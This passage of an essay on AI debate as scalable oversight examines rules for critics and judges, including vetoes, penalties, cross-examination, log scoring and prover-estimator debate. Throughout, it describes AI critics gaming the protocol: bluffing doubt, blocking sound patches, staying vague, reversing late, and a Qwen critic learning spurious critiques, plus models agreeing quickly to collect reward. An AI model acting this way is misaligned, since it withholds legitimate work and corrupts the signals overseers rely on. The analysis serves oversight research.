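Judges can also impose burdens of proof that no written rule states. In the published debate about a minimum value, the judge confirmed the critic's claim that one step failed and concluded that the final answer must be wrong, without working out the correct minimum. The verdict was right, but a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who finds a flaw may then have to solve the problem independently, which is much harder than finding the flaw. A judge who skips this work in effect requires the proposer to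 prove every step.

In the published debate about a geometric sequence, the critic tried to use such a burden of proof by complaining that the proposer had not proved that 64 and 1/4 were the only possible values. The proposer had in fact derived both from a quadratic equation and checked the one special case separately. The judge noticed this, but a judge who considered only whether the complaint sounded serious might have rejected the solution.

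In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave one member of a three-agent panel a limited veto. The agents, a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all ran on GPT-5.5 Chat and decided whether written evidence supported a claim. They first judged separately, then read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts. A fixed program counted the votes. If at least two agents agreed that the evidence supported the claim, or that it did not, their verdict won. If there was no majority, the sceptic's objection could defeat the claim, and if it did not, the panel abstained.

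The veto is therefore a default verdict for unresolved cases. If the advocate votes for a claim, the sceptic votes against it and the expert abstains, the panel rejects the claim. If the sceptic and the advocate swap votes, the panel abstains. Counting majorities first limits the veto's effect. If one claim in ten splits the panel, the veto can decide at most one verdict in ten, whereas a veto applied before the count could overturn any acceptance.

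In a test on 120 claims, the panel got 49 wrong under the original prompts and all seven alternatives that Ji tried. In 40 of these, the evidence supported the claim but the panel said it didn't. The veto may not have caused these errors, since two votes against a claim would have defeated it anyway. The advocate and the domain expert also tended to make the same mistakes (their errors had a correlation of 0.86 across six datasets). Their two votes were therefore often closer to one opinion counted twice, and could outvote the sceptic even when the sceptic was right.

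One rewritten prompt for the sceptic raised accuracy on the 120 claims from 53% to 59%. It told the sceptic to accept valid paraphrases and direct inferences, and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. The panel got seven more claims right, all of which it had previously abstained on. No agent had received new evidence, so the improvement came from changing when the sceptic should object or accept. Ji treats the result as exploratory because it loses statistical significance after correction for testing seven alternatives. However, a second set of 120 claims also showed a gain, of five points.

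Ji's sceptic was not rewarded for rejecting claims. A critic trained to win would use the same veto differently. If the advocate supported a claim and the expert was undecided, the critic could win by keeping the expert undecided, without persuading either of them that the claim was false.

### When rejection is the safer error

Kaplow separates decisions about future conduct, such as drug approvals, licences and mergers, from decisions about what somebody has already done. When deciding about future conduct, an agency can weigh the benefits and harms of each outcome directly, much as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. It may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if the benefit is dramatic and the side effects are mild. Whether to install a patch is also a decision about future conduct, so the acceptance threshold should depend on how harmful it would be to install a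 bad patch or reject a good one.

High stakes alone don't justify a strict burden on the proposer. As Kaplow points out, multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same amount doesn't change their relative weight. A patch that is 90% likely to be safe fails when accepting an unsafe patch is nineteen times as bad as rejecting a safe one. But if attackers are already using the hole the patch would close, the two errors may be equally bad, and the same patch passes easily. Someone other than the debaters should decide which situation applies, because the critic would gain by claiming that every rejection is harmless.

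A strict default also does harm if the critic can trigger it at will. Suppose 10 of 100 patches are unsafe. Each safe patch the team installs gains 1 point and each unsafe one loses 19, so installing them all would lose 100 points. An honest critic who objected to the 10 unsafe patches and, by mistake, to 9 safe ones would leave the team with a gain of 81. A critic who can block any patch by keeping the question open will block all 100, and the team will gain nothing. The default prevents the 100-point loss, but the team could have prevented it without a debate by never installing patches.

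Rejecting unresolved proposals by default may be acceptable where a wrong rejection does little harm. If an AI system asks to delete old backups, the team loses only some storage by keeping them for another month, whereas a deletion can't be reversed. The default does more harm with security updates, because a critic who objects to every update leaves known holes open. Developers who keep losing good updates may also start asking for exemptions, which would let unsafe updates skip the debate too.

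The team can sometimes reduce the harm from accepting an unsafe patch instead of demanding more proof. It could install the patch on one isolated server and keep the old version ready to restore. If accepting an unsafe patch were then only three times as bad as rejecting a safe one, instead of nineteen times, a judge who is 90% confident that the patch is safe would approve the trial.

It can also give a bare objection less effect than a demonstrated flaw. An objection alone might delay a patch by a day for extra testing, while rejecting the patch would require a file that breaks the program. A critic trained to object to everything would then delay every patch by a day. The team could plan around that delay, and the critic could no longer block a sound patch indefinitely by saying it might be unsafe.

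## Rules that make unfounded doubt costly

When a critic's objection delays a sound patch by a day, the team loses time but the critic loses nothing. Researchers have proposed several ways to change that, most of which penalize the critic for raising doubt. Such penalties work only if someone establishes that the doubt was unfounded, and they may also fall on critics who were honestly unsure.

### Paying to continue

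Barnes and Christiano introduced a small score penalty to stop debates from repeating themselves. Their debates moved from one claim to a smaller one, and at first a random draw decided which debater chose the next claim. A dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever they won the draw, so the judge might never reach a claim simple enough to assess. Under the revised rule, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. After each round, both say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is, that debater chooses, and if both are, a random draw decides. If neither is, the debate ends.

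Suppose each choice carries a penalty of 0.02, and it takes ten choices to get from "the patch is safe" to a claim the judge can check. The total penalty is at most 0.20 for any critic, but one who knows where the flaw is very probably wins, while one who is bluffing probably loses. Each critic decides whether raising a doubt is worth the penalty, so nobody has to rule on the doubt itself.

However, the payment deters bluffing only if the critic needs the debate to continue. If the default is rejection, the critic can decline to pay, and the proposer must then spend the 0.20 to remove the doubt. If the default is acceptance, the payment also deters an honest critic who can't locate the flaw. In an argument with 1,024 leaves, ten payments would give that critic about a 0.1% chance of reaching the one false leaf.

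An earlier set of rules put much more at stake. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes human debates that their team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. Each debater could object to parts of the other's argument. The other debater then either challenged the objection or conceded it and made it part of their own argument. A challenged objection could become the subject of the next round, and whoever won the final round won the whole debate.

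The debater most tempted to bluff has the least to lose under these rules. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection that has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater may not want to challenge such an objection, even a weak one. Suppose an honest proposer has a 90% chance of winning if it concedes the objection, but only an 85% chance of winning an argument about it. The proposer will concede, and the judge will see it admit to a flaw that doesn't exist.

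The team told judges to assume they would probably have accepted any objection a debater conceded, but was fairly sure this instruction was wrong. What a judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, and that depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

### Questioning a saved copy

A critic can also avoid refutation by changing what its objection means. It might say that the patch mishandles file lengths and then, when the proposer defends the length checks, claim it meant a library the code relies on. Cross-examination makes this harder. The system saves a copy of the critic after each statement, and the proposer can later question that copy, which has no record of what happened since. If the copy's answer contradicts the critic's later claims, the proposer can show the judge both.

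Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are two primes "between 5 and 10". The claim is true if the range includes 5, but then the larger argument counts 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, the only prime in it is 7. Cross-examination forces the debater to choose a meaning before knowing which part of the argument the opponent will attack.

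The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses none of the judge's time. A debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. This could hurt an honest critic who words an answer carelessly 5% of the time, because at least one of ten answers would then have a 40% chance of looking inconsistent. Requiring the proposer to show all ten would reduce this problem. One commenter on the post worried that a debater might ask a question so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies would answer it differently.

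A critic who always says "there is an error somewhere, but I don't know where" never contradicts itself. Barnes and colleagues hoped that a debater who refused to commit to a claim could not use it later. For example, a critic who wouldn't say whether a length check fails could not later argue that it does. This would prevent the critic from adding a new accusation, but its original, vague one would remain.

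It is also unclear how cross-examination would work in training. Both debaters are copies of the same model, and each has a reason to agree with its own saved copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They thought the game had no equilibrium, meaning no stable combination of strategies for training to settle on.

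### Scoring stated probabilities

A designer can also ask debaters for probabilities and score them against the truth, but some scoring rules reward overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply favours whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

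They therefore use a proper logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards each debater for giving the true outcome a higher probability than the opponent did. The dishonest debater now gains about 0.03 bits when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 bits when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.12 bits. These debaters do best by stating their own beliefs accurately, whereas the debaters in the 2023 short-story study scored points for changing the judge's belief.

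The same rule punishes exaggerated doubt only slowly. Suppose a critic gives every sound step of an argument a 96% chance of being true. For each step that someone checks, the critic loses

−log₂(0.96) ≈ 0.06 bits

compared with a debater who was certain. A proposer who gives 99% to a false step loses −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits. The critic would have to doubt about 113 sound steps, and someone would have to check them all, before it lost as much.

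For a single step this is reasonable, since 96% is close to the truth. But over the 30 independent steps of the earlier patch argument, such doubts imply only a 29% chance that the whole argument holds. Checking every step would lower the critic's score by about 1.8 bits, but a debate that ends with one check lowers it by only 0.06. If the critic values a rejection at 1 bit, exaggerating is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of rejection by more than six percentage points. Giving the accuracy score ten times as much weight would raise that threshold to 59 points.

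The exaggeration is easier to detect over many debates. A critic who gives each step a 96% chance of being sound expects about four false steps in every hundred. If someone checks 100 of these steps and finds them all sound, the critic was probably exaggerating, because that would happen less than 2% of the time if the 96% were accurate.

All of this requires someone to know whether a step is true. If the judge is unsure and scores the debaters according to the judge's own credence q, an honest proposer who says 99.9% does better than a critic who says 96% only when

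q × log₂(0.999/0.96) > (1 − q) × log₂(0.04/0.001),

which means that q must be above about 98.9%. This helps explain why judges in the physics debates often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. A judge who is 97% sure of a sound step will reward the critic for doubting it.

A critic that believes a step has a 96% chance of being true does best to report 96%. Its average loss is then 0.24 bits, compared with 0.28 if it reported 99%. But it would say nothing if that let it avoid any loss. The rules therefore have to require a probability for each step, whether or not the critic wants to object.

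### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed is built around such a requirement. The proposer, called the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, never has to say where a flaw is, but must give probabilities. In the paper, the prover is Alice and the estimator is Bob. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice receives a small payment that is larger, on average, the more likely Bob thinks her answer is.
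2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then offers several sub-claims that together settle the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim they support. If it differs from his previous one in the direction Alice predicted, he pays her in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
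4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. Once a claim is simple enough, a human judge decides whether it is true. One player pays the other according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict and whether Alice predicted the direction of his error.

Alice's gains are Bob's losses, and the stakes grow each round, so the last round matters most. Suppose the stakes double each round, the patch is safe, and Bob pretends to be only 60% sure that it is. Alice twice splits the question in two and always says that his probability is too low.

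| Stage | Bob's probability | Amount at stake | Alice's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The patch is safe: 60% | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| First split | Each part is sound: 80% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second split | Each smaller part is sound: 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Human check | The chosen part is sound: 90% | 1 | 0.10 |

Bob stays consistent by assuming that two parts never fail together. Giving each part an 80% chance of being sound then implies a 60% chance for the patch, so he pays nothing after the first split. But the human eventually finds the chosen part sound, and Bob pays 0.10 for being ten points too low. Alice receives 0.175 in all, compared with 0.125 if Bob had said 100% from the start, so pretending cost him 0.05. Giving up the pretence after the first split would have cost him the same amount, because his new probabilities would have contradicted his 60%.

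In this protocol, either Bob's later probabilities or the human's final check can show that his doubt was unfounded, so Alice doesn't have to convince the judge that Bob was bluffing.

Bob loses nothing on average by doubting honestly if Alice knows no more than he does. Suppose Alice has an obfuscated argument with four sub-claims, and neither player knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice can choose any of them, but she can't expect to gain from her choice. If she knew that a particular sub-claim was sound, Bob would lose on average. An honest critic can't stay silent under these rules, because Bob has to give probabilities in every debate.

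### Which true claims the protocol rejects

The protocol works only if small errors in the sub-claims don't affect the conclusion too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Without this condition, Bob could divide a large doubt among so many sub-claims that his penalty would be very small.

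One example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If exactly a quarter were always wrong, and each was equally likely to be among them, each would have a 25% chance of being wrong but the claim would always fail, so ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs all 30 of its steps to hold, ρ is 30. If exactly one step were always wrong, and each was equally likely to be that step, each would have a one-in-30 chance of being wrong but the conclusion would always fail.

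The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the players split a claim. If Alice can answer every sub-question and her splits are ρ-stable, she can secure an average payment of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does. In the patch example, where ρ and d are both 2, this is the 0.125 that she gets from an honest Bob. The second part limits what Alice can gain by being wrong. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob who can hold her average payment to at most

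(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Once η is small enough, Alice does best by answering almost every question correctly. The second part doesn't require stability, so Bob can still defeat a false argument that is unstable.

Alice loses on a true claim when she can find only unstable ways to support it. Bob can give slightly low probabilities to many sub-claims, and Alice can't show that any of them is far enough off. This can happen even when both players know the original claim is true. The clearest example is a long mathematical proof that needs every line. A patch that is safe only if 30 separate checks all work would have the same problem, unless Alice found another way to defend it, such as overlapping tests that would still be convincing if one were faulty. Training should teach her to look for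 such a defence. Alice also isn't guaranteed to win if she knows a claim is true but can't answer the sub-questions.

For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and using their protocol for less precise claims. That would help with formal proofs, but many arguments about software or law also fail if a single step is wrong, and they have no formal version.

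Stability also affects how many debates training needs for a useful signal, which grows roughly as ρ^d. With three splits into eight sub-claims, training needs about 512 debates if every sub-claim is essential (ρ = 8), but about 64 if ρ is 4. Larger splits soon become impractical, because Bob must give a probability for every combination of answers. There are 256 combinations for eight sub-claims and more than a billion for 30.

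The proof is also limited in practice because it constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, which are not available for the questions debate is meant for. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training still has to find it. The theorem is quite new in its present form. Three mathematicians and computer scientists who joined the paper found and fixed an error in the original definition of stability, and the correction appeared in a July 2026 revision.

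### A small test of the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. Both players were copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model from Meta, and they debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the players for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth.

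Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Longer runs with 3B and 8B models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3B run, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%.

The original protocol doesn't require anyone to trust the estimator, although Guan and Hou call it a "trusted agent". The first part of the theorem protects an honest prover against any estimator, including one that lies. In the original, the estimator earns whatever the prover loses. Guan and Hou instead trained theirs only to be accurate, using the Brier score (the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth) on sub-claims that the larger models had labeled. Their estimator had nothing to gain by manufacturing doubt, so the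 experiment couldn't test whether the original payments deter it.

The Brier score would be a weak deterrent in any case. The penalty is 0.0016 for giving a true claim a probability of 96% and 0.98 for giving a false claim 99%, a ratio of more than 600 to 1. The ratio is about 113 to 1 under the logarithmic score, and about 25 to 1 in the final round of prover-estimator debate if Alice correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error.

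Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and how language models learn, and call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The prover received at most 20 updates in the main run and hardly changed, so the experiment can't show what it would have learned with more training. The debates were also shallow and included no test of obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou acknowledge most of these limits and say their results don't refute the protocol. The experiment does suggest that models must be able to break a claim into relevant parts before this kind of training can work. They sensibly propose first checking the judge's reliability and training the estimator separately.

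### Penalties and simultaneous closing statements

The researchers who saw a Qwen critic learn spurious critiques suggested two simpler fixes but have tested neither. The first would heavily penalize the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious.

The two critics described earlier give the same warning about a malformed file, but the honest one puts the chance of a hole at 25% and the bluffing one puts it at 1%. Suppose the warning raises the chance of rejection by ten percentage points. If the patch is sound, the proposer shows that the warning is baseless 40% of the time. If there is a hole, the proposer wrongly convinces the judge of this 10% of the time. The honest critic then expects to be penalized 32.5% of the time and the bluffing critic 39.7% of the time. If a rejection is worth 1 to each critic, a penalty between about 0.25 and 0.31 deters only the bluffing critic,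 and a larger one deters both.

The range is narrow because the proposer often can't prove that a doubt is baseless, and because an honest hunch is usually wrong. It would be wider if the judge could settle the question with a reliable test. A weak judge might also accept the critic's false objection and reject the proposer's correct reply, and then the penalty would never apply.

Unless critics must name a flaw, the penalty could make them vaguer, because specific claims are easier to disprove. A critic who says that a particular file crashes the program risks the penalty as soon as the proposer runs the file. Saying only that some file might crash it carries very little risk.

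A proposer also has a reason to call every critique spurious, including correct ones, so the designer would have to penalize false accusations too. A commenter on the earlier post by Barnes and colleagues noticed a similar problem with a rule the team had proposed for human debaters, who can't save copies of themselves. A debater who suspected the opponent of changing an answer could demand a test, and would win the debate if a teammate could tell the opponent's answer from one given by the opponent's own partner. A blind guess would succeed half the time, so anyone with less than a 50% chance of winning would demand the test. The commenter's solution was to make sure that a baseless challenge almost never succeeds, and the same principle would be good for objections.

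The second suggestion is to have both debaters write their closing statements at the same time. The critic would lose the advantage of speaking last, which the Qwen critic used for its late reversals. The proposer still couldn't answer a new accusation, so the judge would need to ignore anything that first appeared in a closing statement. An honest critic who found a real hole late in the debate then couldn't report it, unless the rules allowed an extra round for new evidence.

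Simultaneous closings also do not stop a critic from condemning every solution from the start, as the Qwen critic did in two-turn debates. A penalty for inconsistency would address the late reversals more directly. If the critic had to give a probability in each turn, as Bob does, it would be penalized for moving from 95% to 5% whenever the proposer had predicted a fall.

### Working through the disagreement together

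A more radical approach is to stop rewarding anyone for doubt. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models to find the correct answer together. After reading each other's arguments, the models identify the point their disagreement depends on, reconsider how likely each answer is to be correct, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then a weaker model gives the verdict.

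Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. After the discussion, judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which neither model could change its answer and 57.0% when they saw independent arguments from both models. But a judge who always followed the stronger model's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, so the discussion added nothing for a judge who knew which model to trust. Stronger judges, however, did about three percentage points better with debate than with discussion.

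The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, which left few disagreements for a default verdict to settle. One judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, but the judge's accuracy implies that the models agreed on the wrong answer in more than a third of all cases.

Models made some of these mistakes by giving up correct answers. The published figures imply that when GPT-4o had the right answer and its partner disagreed, it switched to the wrong one about 86% of the time. It gave up wrong answers at nearly the same rate. An honest critic like this would usually withdraw a correct warning about the patch once the proposer objected.

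Jiang and colleagues assume that the models mostly follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model could undermine their method as easily as it could undermine debate. They also didn't train the models, so they didn't have to choose a reward. If training rewarded the judge's acceptance, both models could increase their reward by quickly agreeing on whatever sounded plausible. Rewarding correct answers would require someone to know them, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.
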